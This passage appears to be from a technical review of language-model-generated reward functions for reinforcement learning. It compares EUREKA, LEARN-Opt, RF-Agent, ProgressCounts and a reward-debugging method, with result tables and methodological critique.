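Someone must also decide which variables the reward may use. *WATERFALL* (2026) gives the example of a button hidden behind a solid cover. The simulator tracks the button's position, but no camera or touch sensor could detect it, so a reward based on that position would depend on information available only in simulation. This matters most if training will continue on a physical machine. If all training happens in simulation, the reward can use hidden variables as long as the policy does not need them.

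### Building blocks

Most later systems have no fixed menu of reward functions, but many still start from something a person wrote. *EvoNav* (2026), which designs rewards for robots that move among people, gives the model the state and action interface, the metrics, the constraints and a simplified reward from earlier work. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) includes a prompt that has the model write a single line of Python as the reward for allocating phone calls to mothers in India. People supply the list of features, an example reward and the rule that the higher of two states is always better.

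Supplying an example or a starting reward takes more expertise than describing the task, because someone has to know that it works. Supplying one also makes it harder to tell how much of the final reward came from the model.

### Letting the model define success

The task metric is harder to do without, because an automated search needs a way to decide which reward is best. For EUREKA, Ma and colleagues used metrics that came with the benchmark tasks. Someone with a new task has to write a metric, and must know both what the task requires and how the simulator represents it.

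Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, try to remove both this input and the source code. Their system, LEARN-Opt, takes only a written description of the environment and a written objective. A language model extracts the names of the states and actions from the text and writes a batch of candidate rewards. The system then trains a policy on each reward and records what the policy does.

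To judge the recordings, the model then reasons about what good behaviour would look like, proposes a numerical measure, and writes one program to compute the measure and another to rank the candidates by it. The system repeats this to make three independent analysers, which choose the best candidate by majority vote. The model then writes variations on the winner, and the cycle continues for five rounds of eight candidates.

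Cardenoso and Caarls ran LEARN-Opt ten times on each of five simulated tasks, using gpt-4.1-nano, a small and cheap model. To test the ten finished rewards for each task, they trained new policies with four random seeds not used in the search and scored those policies with metrics they had written themselves. They also tested a version of LEARN-Opt that used these metrics during the search.

| Task and measure | Original reward | LEARN-Opt, average of ten runs | LEARN-Opt, best run | With human metrics, average of ten runs |
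|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole: squared angle error × 1,000 (lower is better) | 4.80 | 5.59 | 3.40 | 6.88 |
| Quadcopter: distance from target (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| Four-legged "ant": forward speed | 7.04 | 5.30 | 8.07 | 7.01 |
| Humanoid: forward speed | 5.79 | 4.46 | 5.42 | 4.53 |
| Opening a cabinet: share of steps with it open | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.16 |

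Each of the ten LEARN-Opt runs returned the best reward from its own search, but on average these rewards did worse than the original on all five tasks. EUREKA's average was also worse on all five in the same test. The best LEARN-Opt run beat the original on four tasks, though only narrowly on the quadcopter. Cardenoso and Caarls conclude that anyone using such a system should run it several times and keep the best result.

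That advice partly brings back the input they removed. They used their own metrics to pick the best of the ten runs, on the same four seeds whose scores they report. A user without a metric would have to rely on the analysers to pick the best run, and would probably get somewhat worse results than those in the "best run" column. Human metrics also made an average run much better on the quadcopter and the ant, but changed little for the humanoid and the cabinet.

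Cardenoso and Caarls still relied on source code to write their environment descriptions. The environments had no official documentation, so they adapted another library's documentation and read the code themselves, whereas EUREKA has the model read it. Their descriptions list every observation by number and state when an episode ends. Written descriptions are still useful for physical systems that have no source code, and a good one can contain information that the code lacks. The researchers attribute EUREKA's poor result on the cabinet task to a gap between the objective and what the source code shows.

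The poor averages may partly reflect weak models. Cardenoso and Caarls tried several others, including gemini-2.5-flash and qwen3-coder, and almost all of them also wrote rewards that averaged below the originals. None of these models was among the strongest even in 2025, so one of today's strongest might do considerably better.

### Learning settings and feedback

People must still choose the learning set-up for all of these systems. Xie and colleagues tuned the algorithm's settings until the expert-written reward gave its best results, then used the same settings for the generated rewards. Ma and colleagues also used settings that had been tuned to make the human-written rewards work well. This may put the generated rewards at a disadvantage. Both experiments also relied on having a working reward on which to tune the algorithm, which a person with a new task does not have.

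With PPO, Xie and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.85 for tabletop and mobile manipulation and 0.99 for locomotion. Reward rankings carried over poorly between discount factors in Booth and colleagues' grid world, so a generated reward that works at 0.85 may need another check before anyone uses it at 0.99.

Feedback can come from a person or from automatic statistics about training. A person needs little technical knowledge to say that a robot is lying on its back when it should be on its belly, but has to be available after every training run. Automatic feedback saves that person's time but uses more computing. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) notes that generating reward code often requires either human feedback or an extensive search.

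### Starting again with satellites and underwater vehicles

Robotics benchmarks come with variables, metrics and tuned algorithms, so it is easy to overlook that people had to supply them. This is easier to see when researchers move to another field. *LLM-Driven Automated Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Routing in LEO Satellite Networks* (Casas, da Fonseca and Astudillo, 2026) uses GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 to generate rewards for a simulated network of 140 satellites that pass data to one another.

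One copy of the model proposes a reward without seeing the list of variables, and another checks whether the simulator can provide what the proposal needs. If it cannot, the first copy revises the proposal. This encourages a wider range of ideas than starting from the list would. Everything else about the setting was specific to satellites: the simulator, the variables (queues, link speeds, positions) and the metrics (rate of successfully delivered data, delay, route length).

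The search stopped when a generated reward delivered more data than an expert's reward in a short training run, so an expert had to have designed a reward already. The search took at most three rounds. In the final test, the expert's reward averaged 1,452 megabits per second, Claude's 1,410 and GPT-5.4's 1,324. With ten runs each and standard deviations of 130 or more, these differences are not clear-cut.

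In *ERFSL*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025) use GPT-4o for a simulated task in which underwater vehicles collect data while saving energy and obeying safety limits. People mainly supply a precise list of requirements, each with a numerical objective such as zero violations of a constraint. The model writes one reward term per requirement, and a second prompt checks each term separately. The model then adjusts the terms' weights using summaries of the training logs. When the researchers deliberately made the energy weight 500 times too large, the system needed 5.2 rounds on average to meet the requirements again.

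A language model can take over much of the tedious weight-tuning that people do by hand because the user has already said what each part of the task must achieve. If the description of the environment is incomplete, the model can write code with a placeholder for a missing variable and prompt the user to fill it in.

### The inputs side by side

Every method in the table also needs a task description.

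| Method | Environment information | Building blocks | Measure of success during design | Learning settings | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language to Rewards, Yu and colleagues | Form and list of objects or body parts, written for each robot | Reward functions and default weights | None | None; uses a planner | Optional corrections from the user |
| Text2Reward, Xie and colleagues | Python classes written by an expert | Design advice, helper functions, optional examples | A person's judgement of the video | Tuned on the expert reward | Optional comments from a person |
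| EUREKA, Ma and colleagues | Source code | General tips only | Metric from the benchmark | Tuned on the expert reward | Automatic, with optional human comments |
| LEARN-Opt, Cardenoso and Caarls | Detailed written description | None | Written by the model | Fixed by the researchers | Automatic |
| Reward observation space, Heng and colleagues | Environment code | None | Success test from an expert | Benchmark defaults | Automatic |
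| Satellite routing, Casas and colleagues | Variables in the network simulator | None | Data rate, with the expert reward as target | Simulator defaults | Automatic |
| Underwater vehicles, Xie, Xu and colleagues | Description plus code or an interface | None | A numerical objective for each requirement | Standard settings | Automatic |

Suppose someone wants a simulated arm to follow the instruction "push the box to the mark". Language to Rewards already has a function that brings two named objects together, and could call it once for the hand and the box and again for the box and the mark. But its published list of objects includes a box but no mark, so someone would have to add the mark. For Text2Reward, an expert would write classes for the arm, the box and the mark, and someone might later have to watch a video of the arm and point out that the box had fallen over.

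Given an instruction to push a box to a mark, EUREKA would find the positions in the source code, but a person would have to supply a metric, such as whether the box is within 5 cm of the mark at the end. LEARN-Opt would write its own metric from a description of the variables. It might choose the final distance from the mark, or the average distance over the rollout, which favours a fast shove over a slow, careful push. Both are sensible readings of the instruction, and only the user knows which one is right.

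### The argument that reward engineering is ending

*The End of Reward Engineering* (Su, Sun and Yu, 2026) argues that writing rewards by hand is becoming obsolete, especially when several agents must work together. In a team, it is hard to tell which agent deserves credit for a result. Each agent's learning also changes the problem for the others, and the number of possible joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Tuning reward weights by hand is already slow for one robot and becomes unmanageable for a team.

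Proponents of stating objectives in ordinary language make three claims. First, a sentence captures more of what people mean than a weighted sum does, and "minimise collisions while maximising throughput" applies equally to two robots or twenty, in a warehouse or a hospital. Second, a language model can revise the reward when the agents misbehave, which might take a person days or weeks. Third, people who cannot read code can check an objective written as a sentence.

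The first part of this argument is persuasive about writing code. Models from 2023 could already match many expert rewards on benchmark tasks, and current ones are much stronger. But Su and colleagues leave out the source code, the metric and the tuned algorithm when they summarize EUREKA as working from language descriptions alone. A better model may be able to read more of the source code and need fewer hints, but it can't deduce from a short sentence how much delay the user would accept to avoid one collision.

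This also limits the third claim. The agents learn from the reward code, and very different code can fit the same sentence, even one that everyone approves of. For example, "cross quickly and avoid collisions" would fit the driving reward that favoured crossing an intersection even at a one-in-six risk of crashing. Someone still has to check the reward's weights or the resulting behaviour.

Su and colleagues acknowledge many of the difficulties, including ambiguous language and plausible but unsafe rewards. They expect human engineers to keep refining generated rewards in the near term, and they propose five experiments that they have not yet run. One would use the same sentence about covering an area without duplicated effort for warehouses, robot patrols, sensor networks and traffic. The model would also receive each domain's environment code and write a new reward for each. Success would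 mean reaching more than 80% of the performance of a domain-specific baseline. This would show that the sentence and the procedure can be reused, but not the reward function. Another experiment would record the human hours spent on reward design, which would test the claim about effort much more directly than success rates do.

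## Searching over generated reward code

A language model can write a reward in seconds, but testing it takes a full training run. Most systems therefore ask the model for many rewards, train a policy on each and keep the reward whose policy performs best. Ma and colleagues established this approach in 2023 with EUREKA, and most later systems change only parts of it.

### One EUREKA search

A search goes through these steps:

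1. A script cuts the environment's source code down to the part that computes the observations, leaving out any existing reward. GPT-4 receives this code, a short task description and some general advice, for example to return each term of the reward separately.
2. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions, independently of one another.
3. The system trains one policy with PPO on each reward that runs without errors, and scores the policy by the task metric.
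4. The system takes the round's best reward and summarises its training run as text. For each term, the text lists ten values from different points in training, plus the maximum, mean and minimum. It gives the same figures for the task metric and the length of the episodes. Ma and colleagues call this summary *reward reflection*.
5. GPT-4 receives the winning code and its summary, and writes 16 new versions. After five rounds, the system returns the best reward from any round.

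Ma and colleagues ran five separate searches for each task, since one search can settle on a poor idea. The number of candidate trainings per task is therefore

$$16 \text{ rewards} \times 5 \text{ rounds} \times 5 \text{ restarts} = 400$$

or 11,600 for the 29 tasks in their experiments, less the rewards that crashed. One search took less than a day on a machine with eight A100 graphics processors, so a task with all its restarts could take up to five days.

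Writing 16 rewards at a time makes it likely that at least one will run. Even if each had an independent 70% chance of crashing, all 16 would crash only about 0.3% of the time. In every environment tested, at least one of the first 16 ran. However, each new prompt includes only the best reward from the previous round. It omits the other 15, as well as any higher-scoring reward from an earlier round.

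### Reward reflection

GPT-4 receives the summary with instructions for interpreting it. If the success rate stays near zero, GPT-4 should rewrite the whole reward. If a term hardly changes during training, the policy is not learning to improve it, so GPT-4 should rescale, rewrite or drop it. If a term is far larger than the others, GPT-4 should rescale it.

One search was for a reward that makes a humanoid run. A second-round candidate summed the exponentials of forward speed and torso height. During training, the speed term rose from about 1 to over 200, while the height term stayed at about 3.3. GPT-4 wrote that the height term had little effect. It then flattened both exponentials, which brought the two terms to a similar size, and added a penalty for effort. The task metric rose from 3.79 to 4.37.

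The metric alone could not have shown which term was idle. When Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4 only the metric's values, without the summary of each term, the average score on nine tasks fell by 28.6%. The drop was larger for the more complex robots.

A change to the reward code can improve the metric even when GPT-4's explanation of the change is wrong. In a task where a robot hand turns an object to a target orientation, GPT-4 added what it described as a penalty for spinning the object too fast. For a spinning speed $v$ above 5, the code subtracts $e^{-10(v-5)}$. This is nearly 1 just above the threshold but less than 0.0001 at a speed of 6, so the code barely penalizes very fast spinning. The metric still rose from 9.29 to 10.43. Perhaps the penalty just above 5 was enough to keep the policy slow, or perhaps the second training run was luckier.

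Each candidate reward gets only one training run, so luck can affect which one scores highest. If 16 rewards were equally good and their scores were normally distributed from run to run, the top score would still be about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean on average. Ma and colleagues trained five new policies on each final reward before reporting its score. This keeps the luck of the original run out of the reported figure, but the search may still have spent its later rounds improving a reward that wasn't the best candidate.

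### EUREKA against the experts

The 29 tasks covered ten types of robot, including four-legged machines, a quadcopter, an arm and several hands. Nine tasks came from Isaac Gym and 20 from Bi-DexHands, a benchmark of two-handed manipulation. The researchers who designed the tasks wrote the human rewards, which came with the benchmarks. Both benchmarks appeared around or after GPT-4's training cutoff, so the model had probably not memorised them.

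Ma and colleagues report that EUREKA's rewards outperformed the human ones on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The first figure equals 24 tasks out of 29. Their breakdown is all nine Isaac Gym tasks and 15 of the 20 two-handed ones, and it counts tasks where EUREKA did better than the human reward or about as well. The second figure uses the *human normalised score*,

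$$\frac{F_{\text{method}} - F_{\text{sparse}}}{|F_{\text{human}} - F_{\text{sparse}}|}$$

where $F_{\text{sparse}}$ is the result of training directly on the task metric. A score of 0 means no better than that, and 1 means as good as the human reward. If the human reward barely beats the metric, the denominator is tiny and the score can become enormous. One EUREKA reward for opening a cabinet scored 11.98. Ma and colleagues therefore limited each task's score to between 0 and 3 before averaging.

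EUREKA also did much better than Language to Rewards on the complex robots, where a fixed set of reward terms is limiting. Its results were worse with GPT-3.5 than with GPT-4, but still matched or beat the human-written rewards on most of the Isaac Gym tasks.

These results are strong for a 2023 model, but GPT-4's first-round rewards were worse on average than the human ones, and EUREKA overtook the human rewards only through the search. The comparison is between one human reward, written with an unknown amount of trial and error, and the best of up to 400 candidates, chosen by the same metric used for the comparison. The main results also use the best of the five restarts.

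The 400 training runs used in the search gave the generated rewards an advantage, but the learning settings suited the human rewards. Nobody has measured how these advantages compare. A fairer test would give an expert the same number of training runs, or tune the settings separately for each side.

EUREKA also depends on a ready-made task metric. Cardenoso and Caarls point out that the system can refine a reward but cannot itself define good performance. A policy can therefore score well without following the parts of its instructions that the metric omits.

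### Starting from a human reward

Someone who already has a mediocre reward can use it in place of EUREKA's first round. Ma and colleagues tried this on several two-handed tasks, and on every one the result beat both the original human reward and EUREKA starting without a human reward. For pouring water from a kettle into a bucket, one round of revision raised the success rate from 0.11 with the human reward to 0.91.

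Ma and colleagues suggest that people generally know which variables matter but are less good at turning them into a reward. The kettle reward fits this. It already used sensible variables, namely the distances from the fingers to the two handles and from the spout to the bucket. But the term for bringing the spout to the bucket stayed close to zero throughout training, so the policy learned very little from it.

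The experiment can't confirm the suggestion, though, because a human reward contains formulas, thresholds and an order of stages as well as a choice of variables. Giving GPT-4 only the list of variables would isolate the effect of that choice. Either way, the result is encouraging in practice, because an expert may not need to spend days adjusting weights if a rough reward with the right components is enough to start a search.

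### Counting progress instead of weighing it

In *Automated Rewards via LLM-Generated Progress Functions*, Sarukkai, Shacklett and colleagues (2024) tried to get a good reward from fewer attempts. They reasoned that language models can identify what counts as progress on a task but are poor at choosing weights and scales. Their system, ProgressCounts, therefore asks the model only for a *progress function*, which returns one number for each part of the task and indicates whether that number should go up or down. For the box on the table, it could return the distances from gripper to box and from box to mark, both of which should shrink.

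Fixed rules then divide the range of progress into 1,000 bins. During training the system counts how often the agent has reached each bin, and pays more for the rarely visited ones:

$$r_t = r_{\text{task}} + \frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{c(b_t)}}$$

Here $r_{\text{task}}$ is the sparse reward for success, $b_t$ is the bin the agent has just reached, $c(b_t)$ is the number of visits to it so far, and $\lambda$ is a small weight, 0.001 in the main experiments. A bin with 100 visits gives a tenth of the bonus of a bin with one visit. Once the agent can reliably reach the box, doing so again adds almost no reward, and the agent gains more from reaching unexplored bins where the box has moved. With this bonus, nobody has to choose how much reward to give per centimetre.

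GPT-4 Turbo wrote four progress functions per task, and the system kept the one that led to the best policy. The average success rate on the 20 two-handed tasks was 0.59, which Sarukkai and colleagues report as 4% above EUREKA and 13% above the human rewards. EUREKA tried 80 rewards, 20 times as many, and needed 48 to match the human rewards. That count covers only one EUREKA search. All five restarts would bring it to 400, or 100 times as many as the four progress functions.

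Both parts of the method contribute. Using the sum of the progress values directly as a reward gave an average success rate of 0.45, and counting visits to generic, task-independent bins gave 0.34. Each alternative had only one training run per task, but the differences are large. Some tasks remained almost unsolved, including pressing switches and stacking blocks.

The saving can also go toward longer training. In one task, each hand throws an object for the other to catch, and every method failed at the usual length of training. Sarukkai and colleagues then trained four policies for two billion steps each, which together took about as many steps as 80 ordinary runs. The best policy succeeded 55% of the time and was still improving.

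People supply a little more here than for EUREKA, because they also write a small library of helper functions for each family of tasks. In this case it had three short functions for distances and rotations. The library hardly mattered on two of three tasks. On the third, catching an object underarm, removing the library cut the success rate from 0.76 to zero because GPT-4 Turbo had averaged the object's speed into its measure of progress.

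The method also does not produce a reusable reward in the usual sense. The reward for a given state shrinks as visits accumulate, so it depends on the history of one training run. Only the progress function can be reused.

### Searching a tree of rewards

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Agent*, address EUREKA's short memory instead. Their system stores every reward in a tree, along with the idea behind it, its score and its training summary. It explores the tree with Monte Carlo tree search, a method familiar from game-playing programs:

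1. Starting at the root, the system repeatedly moves to the most promising child until it reaches a reward that has no children.
2. The language model writes eight new rewards from there. Two change the structure and two change the weights. Two borrow terms from high-scoring rewards elsewhere in the tree, one draws on the sequence of changes that led to this point, and one must differ from what the tree already contains.
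3. The system trains a policy on each new reward.
4. It passes the results back up the path, so that a reward with successful descendants gains value.

The most promising child is the one with the highest value of

$$\frac{Q - Q_{\min}}{Q_{\max} - Q_{\min}} + \lambda\left(\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(N_{\text{parent}}+1)}{N}} + \sigma(v)\right)$$

The first part is the reward's value $Q$, which reflects its own score and those of its descendants, on a scale from 0 to 1. The square root favours children with few visits $N$. The last part, $\sigma(v)$, is the language model's rescaled estimate of how closely the reward matches an expert's way of doing the task. This estimate helps early on, when nearly every reward scores zero. The weight $\lambda$ starts at 0.4 and shrinks during the search, so the system explores first and later concentrates on what has worked. The search can therefore return to a weak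 reward, which EUREKA never does.

Gao and colleagues tested RF-Agent on 17 tasks, seven from Isaac Gym and ten from Bi-DexHands, and allowed every method the same number of reward functions. With GPT-4o and 80 reward functions per Isaac Gym task, RF-Agent's average normalised score was 2.68, compared with 2.00 for EUREKA. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini, the scores were 1.70 for RF-Agent and 0.63 for EUREKA.

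The cabinet task inflates these averages because Gao and colleagues did not cap the scores. Policies trained with the human reward succeeded only 11% of the time on this task, and those trained with the plain metric 4%, so every extra seven percentage points adds a full point to the score. Without the cabinet, RF-Agent's lead with GPT-4o shrinks to 1.34 against 1.19, but its lead with GPT-4o-mini is still substantial, at 1.25 against 0.83.

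On the two-handed tasks, each method tried 512 rewards with GPT-4o-mini. For placing an object in a bucket, opening a bottle and stacking blocks, EUREKA's best reward was less than half as successful as the human-written one, while RF-Agent's matched it or did slightly better. Gao and colleagues also made up two tasks with no published reward to imitate, both for a four-legged robot. RF-Agent got the robot to lie on its back in 73% of trials, compared with 64% for EUREKA, and to run to a checkpoint and return in 82%, compared with 52% for EUREKA.

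The extra text in RF-Agent's prompts costs very little. A search for one running task cost $0.32 in model fees, compared with $0.18 for EUREKA. The main burden is training, which took an average of 40 hours per two-handed task on four graphics cards. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the tree does not reduce the number of training runs.

### What to do with a fixed number of training runs

*Beyond Scripted Search* (Li, Tan and Wang, 2026) later ran both systems on the same ten two-handed tasks with another model and did not reproduce RF-Agent's advantage.

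| Experiment | Model | Rewards tried per task | EUREKA | RF-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, seven Isaac Gym tasks, normalised score | GPT-4o-mini | 80 | 0.63 | 1.70 |
| The same without the cabinet | GPT-4o-mini | 80 | 0.83 | 1.25 |
| Gao and colleagues, seven Isaac Gym tasks, normalised score | GPT-4o | 80 | 2.00 | 2.68 |
| The same without the cabinet | GPT-4o | 80 | 1.19 | 1.34 |
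| Li and colleagues, ten two-handed tasks, success rate | MiniMax-M2.7 | 128 | 0.79 | 0.71 |

Li and colleagues gave EUREKA four rewards per round instead of 16, which means many more rounds of feedback. All their searches used a single training seed, so part of the difference may be chance. They also found a weakness in tree search. In runs on seven tasks, 77% of its 684 rewards neither improved on the best so far nor appeared in any later prompt.

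In their own system, an agent keeps every score, training curve and error message in files and chooses what to reread instead of following a fixed rule. It searches the files with ordinary programming tools, writes itself notes and then proposes new rewards. A simple schedule determines when it refines the best reward and when it starts afresh. The system reached a success rate of 0.92 on the ten tasks, but used about 45 times as many input tokens per reward as EUREKA. It also depends on a capable model, since one without step-by-step reasoning brought almost no improvement.

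With a stronger model, the choice of search method seems to matter less. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six published methods on 21 simulated robot tasks. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards, and nearly every search trained 40 policies. REvolve, an evolutionary method that keeps a population of rewards and creates new ones from several existing ones, did best on three of the four groups of tasks. Otherwise, no method, including EUREKA and RF-Agent, consistently beat another. Only four of 30 individual design choices clearly helped, and these were simple, such as showing the model its last four attempts.

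The same study directly tested whether feedback helps by running EUREKA on ten robot-arm tasks and dividing a fixed number of rewards in different ways, from one large round to a long series of single revisions. With 16 rewards in total, the division made no visible difference on seven tasks, but a single round of 16 did worst on the other three, harder tasks. With 80 rewards, one round of 80 did about as well as ten rounds of eight. Ma and colleagues had found a clearer benefit from feedback with GPT-4, where two rounds of 16 beat a single round of 32.

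It therefore makes sense to begin with one wide round. Its training runs can all happen in parallel, and on an easy task one of the rewards will probably work. If none does, a few evolutionary rounds are a better use of the remaining budget than another independent batch, because they use the information in the training summaries. Keeping several parents, as REvolve does, seems safer than keeping one. Tree search is most justified in a long search with a weak model, whose early rewards nearly all fail. There is little evidence that it justifies the extra effort with a strong model.

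Comparing published results requires checking the total search budget, because the number of rewards per search often leaves out repeated searches. Liu and colleagues, for example, matched EUREKA's 80 training runs per search but ran their whole system three times on each task and kept the best result, for a total of 240 runs per task. In Li and colleagues' experiments, a training run took an hour on average for two-handed tasks and over two hours for the kettle task. At an hour each, EUREKA's 400 runs would take nearly 17 days if run one after another.

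Some researchers now search far less. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) includes a EUREKA-style baseline in which GPT-6 Astra writes only four rewards, in two rounds of two, to match the training budget of the paper's other methods. With so few attempts, the quality of the first draft probably matters more than the search rule. The agent in that experiment also builds the environment and the evaluator, but it must do so before the search begins.

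### The next task starts from zero

EUREKA, ProgressCounts and RF-Agent start each new task with no record of earlier tasks, so only the search procedure carries over. Success on 29 tasks is not evidence that any of the 29 rewards would work in another setting.

Ma and colleagues reused one reward to teach a simulated five-fingered hand to spin a pen. EUREKA first found a reward for turning the pen to random orientations. After training a policy on it, they kept the reward but replaced the random targets with a fixed series of orientations that together make up a spin, and continued training. The policy learned to spin the pen many times in a row. Policies trained on only one of the two stages could not complete a single spin. The reward carried over because it measured the distance to the current target, and because the hand, the pen and the simulator stayed the same. People still had to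 design the two-stage curriculum.

More search may not make a reward more general. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* also measures the distance between each round's best reward and the environment's official reward, which the model never saw. A distance of 0 means that two rewards favour the same policies, and random rewards score about 0.65 on the robot-arm tasks. The generated rewards scored between 0.2 and 0.3, so they had much in common with the official ones. But the distance grew slightly over five rounds, even though the trained policies improved.

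This may be harmless, since an official reward is only one way to express a task. It would also be expected if later rounds mostly overfit the reward to one algorithm in one environment, as Booth and colleagues found with hand-written rewards. A search could guard against such overfitting by scoring every candidate under two discount factors or in two versions of the simulator, which would double the compute needed for scoring.

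## Finding out why a generated reward fails to teach the task

A search can discard a bad reward without identifying what is wrong with it, but repairing the reward requires knowing the cause. *RDA* (2026), a paper on automated reward design, points out that quite different failures can produce similar scores. One reward with a 5% success rate might give an endless stream of small bonuses, so the agent ignores the task. Another might never give a bonus because its code reads a variable that does not exist.

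*When LLM Reward Design Fails* therefore treats reward generation as a debugging problem. Most of its tests use MiniGrid, a family of small grid worlds in which the agent sees only nearby squares and earns up to 1 point for finishing the task. In DoorKey-8×8, the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square. In KeyCorridor, which is harder, it has to search for a key in rooms off a corridor.

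### Flooding, misreadings and weak bonuses

The researchers looked through rewards that Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, had written from a basic prompt. One of the most damaging failures was *reward flooding*, in which repeated bonuses swamp the signal for completing the task. In simplified code, one reward for DoorKey-8×8 contained this:

```python
if action == 2:                 # every move forward
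    shaped_reward += 0.02
```

The agent learned to walk in circles and succeeded about 5% of the time. At the discount factor in these experiments, 0.99, walking forever is worth up to 2 points, twice the most that the goal can pay. The usual repair is to pay for a milestone once and record the payment:

```python
if holding_key and not state["key_paid"]:
    shaped_reward += 0.2
    state["key_paid"] = True
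```

The model also misread the environment's variables or interface. These two lines illustrate the kind of mistake:

```python
if action == 0:                 # meant as "go up"; it means "turn left"
    shaped_reward += 0.05
if info.get("has_key"):         # no such field; the real one is "carrying"
    shaped_reward += 0.2
```

Neither line crashes, so a check that only runs the code would miss both errors. The wrong action number rewards the agent for spinning on the spot, which is another case of flooding, and the missing field means the agent never receives the key bonus.

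Finally, shaping can be too weak to matter, as when picking up the key earns only 0.001. The researchers rarely saw this and found it hard to distinguish from a training run that went badly for another reason.

Misreadings come largely from incomplete documentation. When the prompt listed all seven actions and every available field, all the first and final rewards passed an automatic check for undocumented fields and invalid action numbers. Such a check would still accept a valid action number used with the wrong meaning, like the 0 above.

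### The repair loop

The method adds short test runs and a few diagnostic rules to the usual cycle of writing and revising:

1. Haiku reads a description of the environment and writes a reward function. The system runs the function on dummy inputs and, if it fails, returns the error for up to three retries.
2. PPO trains a policy on the reward for 500 episodes, a short run that the researchers call a *probe*. If the policy succeeds at least 95% of the time, the reward goes straight to full training.
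3. Otherwise, the system applies its rules. A mean reward above 0.5 with a success rate below 20% triggers a warning about reward hacking, meaning that the agent may be collecting bonuses without finishing. If both numbers are below 0.1, the warning is that the shaping may be too weak. A third rule detects stalled learning, but only after more than 1,000 episodes, so it can never fire in a 500-episode probe.
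4. Haiku receives its own code, the two numbers, any warnings and a standing list of common mistakes, and writes a revision. Steps 2 to 4 can happen up to three times.
5. PPO trains a new policy from scratch on the last version for 3,000 episodes.

This takes at most four calls to the model and 4,500 episodes, far less than a EUREKA search. No rule detects a misread variable directly. The rules would probably flag the missing key field as weak shaping, and the model might respond to that warning by raising a bonus that the agent never receives.

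In one DoorKey-8×8 run, Haiku's first reward gave one-time bonuses for the key and the door, but also 0.01 per step for holding the key. The probe succeeded 29% of the time. Haiku replaced the per-step bonus with a bonus for getting further to the right than before, which raised success to 67%. Larger bonuses raised it to 78%. The last version used progress to the right only to decide when to penalise the agent for being stuck, and full training reached 99%.

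Under the published thresholds, none of those probe success rates could have triggered any of the rules. The improvements in this run presumably came from the code, the two numbers and the standing list.

### Results beside hand-crafted rewards

The researchers ran each condition with ten random seeds, each with its own generated reward. "One-shot" below means a single reward from the basic prompt, with no probe. People wrote the hand-crafted rewards and tuned the sizes of the bonuses.

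| Success rate (%) | No shaping | One-shot | After refinement | Hand-crafted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3 | 58.3 | 97.6 | 100.0 |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7 | 31.2 | 86.7 | 29.2 |
| UnlockPickup (key, door, then a box) | 0.1 | 15.8 | 24.3 | 18.9 |
| LavaGap (cross a gap in lava) | 64.4 | 38.2 | 54.4 | 63.1 |
| FourRooms | 27.2 | 19.9 | 23.3 | 17.7 |

On the two tasks where refinement helped most, the agent has to complete a sequence of steps that the code can easily detect. In LavaGap and FourRooms, which mainly require finding a way to the goal, the agent did best with no shaping. On two of the hardest tasks, every method stayed below 1%.

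Extra training does not explain the gains. With 4,500 episodes, the unshaped agent still succeeded 4.7% of the time on DoorKey-8×8 and 12.9% on KeyCorridor. Longer training did help with the one-shot rewards on KeyCorridor, where the success rate rose to 54.8%.

The 86.7% success rate on KeyCorridor is probably too high. Its standard deviation across seeds was 28.5 points, and smaller reruns of the standard pipeline, with three to five seeds, averaged between 35% and 71%. In one rerun, removing the plain-language descriptions of events ("opened door") from the interface raised success from 55.2% to 86.8%. Judging from the generated code, these descriptions can lead the model to write overly specific rules. The DoorKey-8×8 result is much steadier, since nearly every rerun of the standard pipeline scored above 90%.

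### Which part of the feedback helps

Haiku might have improved its rewards just because it had more attempts. The researchers tested this by removing parts of the feedback.

| Feedback for each revision | DoorKey-8×8 (%) | KeyCorridor (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate and mean reward only | 68.6 | 11.5 |
| Both numbers and a static list of failure types | 87.6 | 70.7 |
| Both numbers, the list and warnings from the rules | 97.6 | 86.7 |

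Retrying with only the numbers was little better than one-shot generation on DoorKey-8×8 and worse on KeyCorridor. The static list recovered much of the gain without any diagnosis. The warnings added another 10 and 16 points, but with ten seeds and such large scatter, those differences could be due to chance.

If a fixed list helps this much, it could be included in the first prompt. A later experiment included it there for three models, along with complete documentation of the interface. Each refined reward and its comparison started from the same first reward and used the same training seed.

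| Model | DoorKey-8×8, first reward (%) | Refined (%) | KeyCorridor, first reward (%) | Refined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.2 | 94.6 | 52.1 | 46.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.1 | 99.9 | 84.2 | 99.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.5 | 99.6 | 62.7 | 77.9 |

Haiku's first rewards were now about 21 points better on both tasks than with the basic prompt, so refinement had less to fix. None of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

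Refinement may still help when the prompt is good. For Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, it improved four of the ten seeds and left six unchanged. With only four changes, the lowest p-value the researchers' test can give is 0.125, so it could not have found a significant effect. Opus 5's refined rewards succeeded almost every time on both tasks, which is what someone using the method would care about.

A simple alternative to diagnosis was also tested with the same prompt, number of model calls and number of episodes. Haiku wrote two rewards, the system kept the better one, and Haiku revised it twice without warnings. This reached 98.4% on DoorKey-8×8 and 61.7% on KeyCorridor, both higher than the results for Haiku's refined rewards in the table, though again not significantly.

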